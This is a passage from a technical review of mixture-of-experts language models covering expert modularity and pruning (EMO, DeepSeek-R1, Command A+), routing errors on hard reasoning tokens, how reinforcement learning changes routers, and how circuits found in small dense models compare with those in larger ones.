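Random pool sizes did better at every size, even 32. They also make the rule less restrictive than the example of 32 suggests, because the average pool contains about 68 experts, more than half of the total. Only about a fifth of documents get a pool of 32 or fewer.

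### Removing most of the experts

The researchers trained EMO and an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens, then ran a final phase of 50 billion tokens. The ordinary model apparently used global balancing too, because the paper lists small-batch balancing among the outdated features of an earlier model, OLMoE. If so, global balancing alone was not enough to make its experts separable.

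For each subject in MMLU and in its harder version, MMLU-Pro, the researchers ranked the experts by their average routing probability on sample questions. They kept the highest-ranked experts in each layer, deleted the rest, and tested the model on other questions from the same subject. They did the same for the mathematics problems in GSM8K. EMO scored as follows, without any further training:

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
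|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

The researchers report that EMO lost about 1 point with a quarter of its experts and 3 points with an eighth. The ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points. It scored 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so a 15-point drop leaves it barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

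The ordinary model also stopped producing sensible text when it had only eight experts per layer. It answered a simple question about how long two friends had slept by repeating the number 2005. With 32 experts, it wrote proper sentences but subtracted the wrong number. EMO solved the same problem with eight experts per layer.

One sample question, with the worked examples in its prompt, was enough to pick a good group of experts for EMO. The choice of experts matters, since randomly chosen groups soon fell to chance performance. In an earlier version of EMO trained on 130 billion tokens, small groups scored below small models trained from scratch on MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, as expected if each group covers only part of the model's knowledge.

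The paper compares each subject's group with random groups, but not with groups chosen for other subjects. If a physics group did equally well on law, it would be self-sufficient but not distinct. The groups may also be partly specialised in answering multiple-choice questions, because the researchers used such questions both to choose the groups and to test them. Zhou and colleagues found that, in ordinary MoEs, written and multiple-choice tasks with similar content shared only 35% of their most important neurons on average, whereas samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%.

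The pools resemble the expert dropout in Cook and colleagues' small network, since both prepare the model during training for the test in which experts are removed. Dropout lowered that network's accuracy by about 12 points before any experts were removed, while EMO loses at most about 2 points on any set of benchmarks.

### Larger ordinary models under similar tests

Wang, Bhagia and Min conclude that a model has to learn modularity during training, and that choosing experts better afterwards can't make up for its absence. They base this on a second removal test that used EASY-EP, a better way of selecting experts. EASY-EP helped the ordinary model when many experts remained, but accuracy still fell sharply as the groups shrank.

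However, the researchers who developed EASY-EP got much better results from a far larger ordinary model. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, removed experts from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. EASY-EP scores each expert on 25 sample problems and the model's own answers to them:

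score = Σ (routing weight × length of the expert's output × change in the token's vector), over all tokens

The last factor is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the token's vector before and after the experts' update. An expert therefore scores highly if it makes a large contribution to tokens that the layer changes a lot. Dong and colleagues compared this with simply adding up each expert's routing weights. The average below covers eight benchmarks, including the AIME mathematics competition and questions from the US medical licensing exam:

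| Experts kept | Selected by | Average | AIME 2024 | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (all) | – | 67.2% | 77.1% | 92.7% |
| 128 | Routing weight | 56.5% | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 128 | EASY-EP | 66.6% | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| 64 | Routing weight | 8.8% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 64 | EASY-EP | 45.2% | 72.8% | 26.6% |

R1 performed almost as well with half its experts. With a quarter, it still solved most of the competition problems but failed the medical exam. So an ordinary MoE can have a nearly self-sufficient group of experts for mathematics, even for problems much harder than EMO can solve. If the researchers had selected experts by routing weight alone, R1 would have appeared to have no such group.

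This is an exception to the claim that ordinary MoEs break when experts are removed, and it occurs in R1, which is nearly 50 times the size of EMO. R1 also has twice as many experts per layer, was trained on far more data, and had reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Any of these differences could make its mathematical ability easier to separate.

Dong and colleagues also tested how distinct the expert groups were by removing only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one subject and no other. Without the mathematics experts, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 9.8 points, while the science score fell by 1.7 and the programming score rose by 2.0. The removal mainly hurt mathematics, but the model still solved 67% of the AIME problems, so it doesn't depend entirely on these experts.

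In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) applied a stricter test to another large model and found much less modularity. The model, Command A+, has 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. Before removing any experts, they identified 16 for each of six categories: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. A group counted as a module only if removing it hurt performance on its own category more than removing random experts did, and at least three times as much as it hurt performance on any other category of the same kind.

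Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Without it, the model's perplexity on Arabic text rose from 8.2 to 49, while the increase in loss for English, the next most affected language, was less than a quarter as large. Spanish passed on one collection of texts but was borderline on another. Mathematics passed or failed depending on the measure. Removing its experts lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on MMLU-Pro, though these samples had only 25 and 80 questions. Salomone and colleagues removed an eighth of the experts, whereas EMO keeps an eighth, so their result is evidence against distinctness in Command A+ but not a direct test of self-sufficiency.

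Zhou and colleagues' work on neurons may explain why removing whole experts often does so much damage. In their six models, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important to only one subject. Even a perfect choice of which experts to keep would therefore lose some of these neurons.

### Topics instead of word types

To see how EMO divided work among its experts, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. EMO's clusters matched subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews, while the ordinary model's matched kinds of word such as prepositions and proper names. Ai2's announcement of *EMO* gives the example of a health article whose tokens nearly all belong to the health cluster in EMO. In the ordinary model, the largest share belongs to a cluster for possessives and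 definite articles.

The training rule alone would make tokens from one document use similar experts. Different health articles also use the same experts, which is more informative because the rule doesn't require it. The first tokens of documents form their own cluster, but routing by subject is often stable from the second token onwards.

A second comparison used 20 million web documents that other researchers had sorted into 24 domains. Wang, Bhagia and Min calculated the cosine similarity of average expert use for each pair of domains. It was above 0.6 for most pairs in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers. Expert use was more similar between related domains than between unrelated ones. In the early layers of both models, expert use differed little between domains, which fits the earlier finding that early routing depends mainly on the token itself.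 A pool in those layers may therefore have little benefit.

### From 130 billion to a trillion training tokens

The two versions of EMO offer a rare test of how separability changes as one aspect of scale grows, with the architecture held fixed. The scores in the first column are for a model that appears to be the 130-billion-token version, since its MMLU score with all experts is identical:

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU, 130 billion tokens | MMLU, 1 trillion tokens |
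|---|---|---|
| All | 38.1% | 42.8% |
| 32 | 37.0% | 41.4% |
| 16 | 36.4% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 36.1% |

The model with more training loses 1.4 points instead of 1.1 with 32 experts, and 6.7 instead of 4.4 with eight. But it also scores further above guessing. As a share of that margin, the loss with 32 experts is 8% for both models, and with eight it rises only from 34% to 38%. The groups thus remained separable after training on nearly eight times as much data, although the smallest became slightly less adequate.

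The gap between the full EMO model and the ordinary model also hardly changed with more training data. With a trillion tokens, EMO averaged 57.9% on five generative tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary model. The gap was the same 1.8 points with 130 billion tokens. On GSM8K, EMO scored 12.0% and the ordinary model scored 13.9%. EMO was slightly behind on four of the five sets of benchmarks at both amounts of data and ahead only on MMLU, though the paper describes the two models as matching. The differences are small enough that a second training run might change some of them.

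These tests are easy by 2026 standards, and EMO still fails most of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about twice as many parameters, solves 95% of GSM8K problems. A group of experts that preserves a score of 12% may not preserve the ability to reason through a long problem. The researchers also trained only one size of model.

They did test whether the rule has to apply from the start, by taking the ordinary model after its trillion tokens and adding the rule only for the final 50 billion:

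| MMLU | All experts | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule throughout | 42.8% | 41.4% | 39.9% | 36.1% |
| Rule in the final phase only | 42.3% | 38.8% | 35.4% | 32.1% |

The late version lost 3.5 points with 32 experts and 6.9 with 16, more than twice as much as EMO. It still did far better than the ordinary model, even though it followed the rule for less than 5% of its training. That makes the method more practical for large models, because a developer could try it without repeating all of pretraining. Waiting until after pretraining might be less effective. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing between pretraining checkpoints (correlations of 0.84 to 0.94) but hardly changed in later training (correlations above 0.99).

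No one seems to have published an independent replication of EMO, or a larger version of it, by December 2026. Ai2 released the model, the matched ordinary model and the training code in May, so other researchers could already test one subject's experts on another subject. But they would have to train EMO again to check whether the same subjects end up sharing experts.

### ModuleFormer's token-level objective

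An earlier attempt to train separable experts used a different objective. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to maximise the mutual information between tokens and experts:

mutual information = H(experts) − H(experts, given the token)

The first term is the entropy of average expert use, which is highest when all experts are used equally. The second is the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, averaged over tokens, which is lowest when the router gives all the probability to one expert. The objective therefore rewards using every expert while routing each token decisively.

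A router can achieve this without forming groups for subjects. For example, it could always send punctuation to expert 1, function words to expert 2, nouns to expert 3 and verbs to expert 4. If the four types were equally common, the mutual information would be log 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value with four experts, but almost every document would use all four. EMO's rule would prevent this arrangement whenever the pool had fewer than four experts, because the rule applies to a document's tokens together.

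Shen and colleagues further trained a model on Python code, with another penalty that concentrated the work on fewer experts. They could then remove 40% to 50% of its parameters without lowering its score on the programming test HumanEval. But they compared this only with removing whole layers from the same model, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary MoE would have done worse.

The ModuleFormer researchers compared their model with dense models and with a version trained using an ordinary balancing loss, so *EMO* isn't quite right that they compared it only with dense ones. That version had about the same benchmark scores, and its expert use differed less between domains, but the researchers didn't repeat the removal test on it. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than ordinary MoEs and deteriorated badly with less than 40% of its experts.

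### FlexOlmo's fixed domains

Another way to get separable experts is to decide in advance what each one is for. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) wanted to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter dense model on public text. They then used this model to make a two-expert model for each of seven other data sets, including news, code and academic papers. In each, they froze one expert and trained the other on the new data. Because every new expert had trained alongside the same frozen one, the researchers could combine them all in one MoE without training them together.

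The resulting model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token. Removing the news expert lowered the model's score for writing news and had little effect on other tasks. Salomone and colleagues looked for this kind of selective effect in Command A+, but here the researchers had assigned the data to each expert.

Fixing the domains lowers scores compared with an ordinary MoE trained on all the same data. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8% on 24 tasks, while the ordinary MoE scored 51.5% but needed about twice the computation. With equal computation, the ordinary MoE was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3%.

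Ai2 has since extended the approach to the later stages of training with a method called BAR. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, then combined them with the original model. The combined model averaged 49.1%, compared with 50.5% for a dense model retrained on everything. Adding the safety expert last raised the safety score from 74.9% to 94.0% and changed the mathematics and code scores by less than two points.

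Both methods need someone to define the domains, and it isn't obvious which expert should handle a subject that nobody planned for. With EMO, a few sample questions are enough to select a group of experts for any subject after training. This makes EMO the closer counterpart to the small network, whose training also encouraged separate routes without specifying which tasks should share them.

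## Routing on hard reasoning problems

A language model can use more experts on hard tokens and still choose the wrong ones. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested routers' choices token by token. For the hardest tokens, they almost always found another set of experts that gave the next token of a correct solution a higher probability. But much of this advantage may depend on knowing that token in advance, and retraining a router captured little of it. Other researchers have found that adding experts improves factual recall more reliably than reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning while the routers stay fixed.

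### Swapping the experts for one token

The main test used Qwen3-30B-A3B and 100 problems from level 5 of MATH, the hardest level. For each problem, Yoon and colleagues kept one of the model's solutions that reached the right answer. They then examined one token and one layer at a time. Here, a route is the set of experts that processes one token in one layer.

1. Take the 32 experts with the highest router scores, out of 128.
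2. Add random noise to their scores and select the top eight. Do this 32 times to get 32 alternative routes.
3. Run the model with each alternative in place of the router's own choice, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Record the probability that the model gives to the next token of the solution.

Every route has eight experts, so all routes use the same amount of compute. The alternative routes are still more likely to include experts with a high router probability. With the type of noise used, an expert with twice the router probability of another ranks above it two-thirds of the time.

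The researchers sorted tokens by their average probability under the 32 alternatives. They called a token confident if the average was above 0.9, ambiguous if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and fragile if it was 0.5 or less. These are the results for the final layer:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% | – |
| Router's route is the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
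| Router's route is in the top 10 | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Probability with the router's route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% | – |
| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% | – |

The choice of route matters much more on fragile tokens, where the best route adds 20.4 percentage points, than on confident tokens, where it adds only 0.2.

The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in a middle one. The router chose the best route for 4.1% of fragile tokens in the first layer and 2.9% in the middle one, which is close to chance. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the gap is largest in the final layer because no later router can correct a mistake made there.

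They repeated the final-layer test on two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and on three other models. The table covers fragile tokens only:

| Model | Problems | Router's route is best | Probability with router's route | Probability with best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME | 0.6% | 37.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | HMMT | 0.7% | 37.5% | 56.5% |
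| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | 1.6% | 50.0% | 71.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH level 5 | 1.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MATH level 5 | 0.6% | 42.6% | 67.5% |
| OLMoE | MATH level 5 | 6.4% | 57.3% | 78.1% |

The gap appears throughout the table, but the AIME and HMMT rows come from only ten solutions each. The models also differ more than the gaps suggest. OLMoE's own routes gave fragile tokens an average probability of 57.3%, while the alternative routes averaged at most 50% by definition, so its router has useful information about hard tokens. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's route was the best on only 4.6% of confident tokens, barely above chance.

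This study compares easy and hard tokens within a trained model, so it can't show what happens as models grow. The four models have 7 to 30 billion parameters, and the gap doesn't consistently grow or shrink with size. It is 20.8 points in OLMoE, the smallest, and 20.4 in Qwen3, the largest.

### How much of the gap is hindsight

A route no different from the other 32 would be the best 3% of the time, so the router's 0.8% is less of a failure than it sounds. Yoon and colleagues also found that the probability with the router's route stayed close to the average of the alternatives. So on fragile tokens, Qwen3's router does about as well as a typical draw from the experts it rates highly. Its route is rarely the best, probably because it has no added noise and so lies near the middle of the alternatives, which vary in both directions.

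The 20-point gap also arises partly because the best route is selected after the next word is known. Suppose a solution could continue equally well with "So" or "Thus", and the router's route gives each a probability of 50%. One alternative route gives "So" 70% and "Thus" 30%, and another does the reverse. Whichever word the solution contains, one of the alternatives gives it 70%, 20 points more than the router's route. But neither alternative is better in general, and choosing between them would require knowing the next word.

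With 32 alternatives, this effect can be large. If their probabilities varied randomly around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would average about 61%, almost exactly the figure for Qwen3. A gap of that size can therefore arise without any route being reliably better, though this doesn't prove that the whole gap is random.

The choice of text also matters because the model wrote these solutions using its own routes. A fragile token may be only one of several acceptable continuations. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the actual next token was chosen by luck.

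### Why training might miss better routes

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that training scores only the route that the model ran. If C is the loss on the next token, sⱼ is the router's score for expert j and y is the layer's output, the gradient is:

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ · ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − y) if expert j is selected, and 0 if it isn't

Here gⱼ is the expert's weight, Eⱼ(x) is its output, and ∇C measures how the loss changes with y. If moving y towards expert j's output would lower the loss, training raises that expert's score. When a router selects experts 1 and 3 out of four, training can shift weight between them, but the gradient contains no information about what expert 2 would have contributed.

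Load balancing depends only on counts and router probabilities, so it would affect expert 2's score the same way whether expert 2 would have helped with this token or made the prediction worse.

The description of the gradient is correct, but the researchers didn't test whether it causes the gap. Testing this would require training a model that also learns from routes it didn't take, which they propose as future work. Routers also get some indirect information about alternative routes, because similar tokens sometimes go to different experts during training.

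### Retraining only the last router

Choosing routes before seeing the next token is a better test of whether good ones are available. Yoon and colleagues tried this by retraining only the final layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's weights. They did so for two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, using about 2,200 correct solutions to MATH problems for each.

Training used only tokens to which the model assigned a probability below about 90%. For each one, the method sampled alternative routes and found the one with the lowest loss. If that route had a lower loss than the router's current choice, training raised the scores of the experts found only in the better route and lowered those of the experts found only in the current one, with larger adjustments for larger differences in loss. After training, the model used ordinary top-k routing with no search.

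The researchers tested both models on 60 AIME problems and 30 HMMT problems, with 160 answers to each. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate for one problem is:

pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from n. With 16 correct answers out of 160, pass@1 is 10% and pass@8 is about 58%.

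Yoon and colleagues present the results only as curves. The retrained models are slightly ahead at most values of K, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap over part of the range. The researchers call the differences small and treat them as a check that some improvement is possible. Even that conclusion is tentative, because the intervals reflect only randomness in the answers to these problems. Other problems or a second training run could give a different result.

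Measurements on individual tokens are consistent with this. On solutions written by the original model, the retrained router's route was the best on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% before retraining. But the average probability of the next token on fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Some tokens moved between groups, so an average over all tokens is a fairer comparison. Weighted by group size, that average rose from about 89.6% to about 89.8%. The best sampled routes would have given about 93.6%.

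The retrained router thus captured only a small part of the apparent room for improvement. A more flexible router or longer training might capture more. The experiment provides some evidence that this room for improvement isn't entirely due to hindsight, since the retrained router selected experts without access to the next token and was tested on new problems.

Experiments that change the routing in other ways also suggest that default routes can be improved. *C3PO* (2025) adjusts the weight given to each expert for each question at test time, which raised accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge by 15 points. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, strengthening experts associated with a subject raised the scores of Kimi-VL, a model that handles images and text, by 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.0 in physics. Strengthening random experts generally didn't help, which suggests that the gains depended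 on which experts were strengthened.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*, varied a model's routes while training it to reason. Their method always keeps the highest-scoring experts and samples the rest from the next-best candidates. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, it raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and pass@8 by 4.5 compared with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Adding noise to all the experts' scores often lowered accuracy, so their original ranking contains useful information. The method's gains may come from more varied answers during training instead of better routes.

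### More experts for recall and for reasoning

Even with good routing, adding experts may not help with every kind of task. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active, at three widths. They tested memory with TriviaQA and HellaSwag, and reasoning with the mathematics problems in GSM8K and GSM-Plus.

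With the width and k held fixed, adding experts always reduced the training loss, and scores on the memory tests rose as well. Scores on the mathematics tests rose at first, but fell once there were too many experts. The best proportion of active experts also depended on the amount of computation. In models with few active parameters, using a smaller share of the experts improved both memory and mathematics scores. In models with many active parameters, it still improved memory scores but lowered mathematics scores. Programming scores followed the same pattern as mathematics scores.

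Nakamura and colleagues relate this to the number of training tokens per parameter, counting all of a model's parameters. Reasoning was best at about 20 tokens per parameter. At the largest width, a model with 16 experts per layer has about 6.4 billion parameters and 19 tokens for each, while one with 128 experts has about 52 billion and only 2.4 tokens for each. The extra experts can store more facts, but each expert gets less training. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, models with more active experts were better at reasoning.

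To test whether reasoning could recover after pretraining, the researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K and, separately, took the most common of 128 answers to each problem. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse. Increasing k only when running the model didn't help.

These results may not apply to current large models, which have far more training data. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per parameter. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model with 1.02 trillion parameters pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more data could make larger numbers of experts worthwhile for reasoning.

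The kind of training data also matters. Training one model, with 16 experts per layer, on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion raised its TriviaQA score from 27.9% to 53.5%, but its GSM8K score only from 31.8% to 36.3%. Most of the added text was general web text with little mathematics in it. The longer training run wasn't repeated with other numbers of experts, so it's unknown whether the best number changed.

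Nakamura and colleagues measured scores but not routes, so their results don't show whether pathways form. The results do show that a larger pool of experts can help one kind of task and harm another, and that we can't tell which from a lower training loss.

### Experts for planning and checking

Solving a long problem involves several kinds of steps, and a model may use different experts for each. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, had GPT-5.5 label the sentences in Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. They trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from router scores. On single tokens at one layer, it scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.10 for always guessing the most common label.

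Some of this information could come from the token's vector alone, so a comparison across subjects is a better test of whether the experts have distinct roles. For each kind of reasoning step, the researchers found the ten experts in one layer whose use increased most. These groups of ten overlapped by 51% on average between six data sets covering mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, compared with 20% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the ten experts were the same in all six data sets. So some of the specialisation depends on the type of reasoning step rather than the subject.

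Suppressing 200 planning experts across Qwen3's layers shortened its solutions to MATH problems by 22%. In tests of four models on four benchmarks, the best settings shortened answers by a median of 30%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Suppressing the same number of random experts made answers longer in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

The models still planned, but after reaching an answer they more often planned to finish and less often planned another check. The suppressed experts therefore influence what the model does next, but the model can plan without them. This is evidence for distinct routes and against the idea that planning depends on one small group of experts. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters.

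### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This training can quickly change the routing. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that after each update of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts selected for the same answer were different.

Some differences in routing come from software rather than learning. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train on them with another, and small numerical differences between the two can change which experts score highest. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such programs on a 24-layer model. The programs selected different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 layers per token, and selected the same experts in every layer for only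 8% of tokens. A common fix is to record the experts used for an answer and reuse them when training on it.

The strongest evidence on whether reasoning gains need new routing comes from the trillion-parameter model in *MiMo-V2.6*. When Xiaomi let the model's routers change during reinforcement learning, the load across experts became very uneven within 20 steps. In the layer Xiaomi tracked, the share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%. Xiaomi then restored the original routers and kept all the other weights from step 20. The load balance recovered, and benchmark scores stayed the same.

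The router changes had therefore not measurably improved performance by that point. Xiaomi froze the routers for the full training run, during which the model's score on the programming benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. A frozen router can still send tokens to different experts than before, because training changes the vectors it receives. But the model improved without learning a new way to assign vectors to experts.

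*Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a model that reasons about sound. Reinforcement learning changed the routers in the model's upper layers about three times as much as the experts, from which the paper infers that the model mainly learned to route tokens differently. But the size of a change doesn't show whether it was useful, as with MiMo's drifting routers. Restoring the audio model's original routers would test this directly.

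Results from a smaller model are closer to Xiaomi's. In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that runs all 128 experts for every token, then trained the normal version, with eight active experts, to imitate it. The normal version's average mathematics score rose from 37.6 to 59.8, while the number of experts it never selected in the mathematics tests rose only from 27 to 44, out of 6,144 across all layers. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrated the load much more and gave lower scores. However, similar loads don't guarantee similar routes, since two experts could exchange half their tokens and keep the same loads.

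Comparing the experts chosen for each token avoids that problem, but it doesn't predict performance either. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the 16-billion-parameter Moonlight model on worked programming answers, without reinforcement learning. Ordinary training left 48% of the selected experts unchanged, and so did a method that gently pulled the router towards its original choices. But the model scored 41.4% on programming tests with the gentle pull and 28.3% with ordinary training. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the gentle pull gave no clear benefit. Lee and colleagues didn't train on long reasoning solutions, where routing may change differently.

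## Circuits found in small models and looked for in larger ones

Nobody appears to have traced one pathway through both a small MoE and a large one, but researchers have made similar comparisons in ordinary, dense language models. They look for circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a particular behaviour. A circuit's algorithm can reappear in larger models of the same family, but the components that carry it out often change, even between copies of one model. The number of components depends on architecture and training as well as model size.

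Most of these studies look at attention heads. Each transformer layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each move different information between tokens. To find out whether a head matters, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs with different correct answers, copy the head's output from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer shifts.

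### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia, a family of dense models trained on the same data. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. They chose four tasks simple enough for small models. In one, indirect object identification, a model has to continue "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to" with "Ann". The others were choosing a pronoun that fits a name, giving a war an end date later than its start, and making verbs agree with their subjects.

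For each task, the researchers kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced everything else with activity from a contrasting input. This is close to the self-sufficiency test for pathways. In the 160-million-parameter model, the circuit for indirect objects has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name, here "Tom", has appeared before.
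2. Other heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. The last group copies the remaining name to the output or lowers the score of the repeated one.

To check whether larger models use the same steps, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of disabling the heads that perform one step with the effect of disabling every head that could have performed it. If the first lowers the model's score by 3 points and the second by 4, the step gets 75%. These percentages were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the final step. In the first step, the larger models also used a type of head that the 160-million-parameter model didn't.

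The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, yet the model continued to perform the task. Circuits also contained more components in larger models, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

One algorithm persisted across a 17-fold range of model sizes, but the researchers traced it in detail for only one task. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. A large model might then solve a hard problem in a way that no small model does. The Pythia models' shared training data could also explain some of their agreement.

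Comparing separately trained copies of one model shows how much circuits vary at a fixed size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares copies of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, following the heads that attend to the previous token. These heads developed along similar curves in every copy, but their positions in the network were less consistent. In larger models, the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak.

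Even the number of heads in a circuit can differ between models of the same size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, with five retrained models, all at least 98.9% accurate on the task. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that carried the information needed for the answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, as none of its 10,296 possible pairs was enough. Each retrained model needed only two, and exactly one pair was enough in each. So if a larger model needs one more head than a smaller one, size may not be the reason.

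Circuits can also look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They made versions of the task with common and rare tokens, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. An observer could easily mistake these differences for evidence that the models use a separate mechanism for rare tokens.

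Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other kinds of token. Connections found only in the rare-token circuit, for example, also helped with common tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the performance. The researchers call the apparent differences in function between circuits "phantom specialization". They arise because the search method removes connections one by one, and when several are interchangeable, small differences in the input determine which ones remain.

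The same could be true of pathways in an MoE, since two subjects may use different experts that compute nearly the same thing. This is another reason to test one subject's experts on the other subject.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Before 2023, researchers had worked out circuits mainly in models about the size of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied the same methods to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter (A, B, C or D) on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did not study how it retrieves the facts.

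Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one feed-forward part, for a total of 5,200 components. Of these, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward parts accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question. The methods for finding important components therefore transferred to a model about 600 times larger.

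Explaining what the components do was harder. Some of the heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Where a head attends depends on a comparison between two sets of vectors, one for the current token and one for the earlier tokens. The researchers could compress these vectors to three dimensions without making the heads work worse on ordinary questions. They guessed that the three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "third item".

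If the heads encode only a position in a list, the compressed heads should also work when the list has other labels or formatting. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introduction to the prompt made no significant difference. But when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Replacing the letters with numbers was uninformative because Chinchilla itself then did badly. The heads seem to encode both a position in a list and something specific to the usual letters. An explanation that fits the original inputs can therefore be partly wrong in ways that appear only when the inputs are altered.

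Detailed tests in larger models are still rare. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), much of the detailed work on circuits has been on small and mid-sized models, and it is still unclear how reliable automated searches are in the largest ones. The biggest industrial teams have also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned to problems with more immediate uses, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic.

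### Counting heads in two families of models

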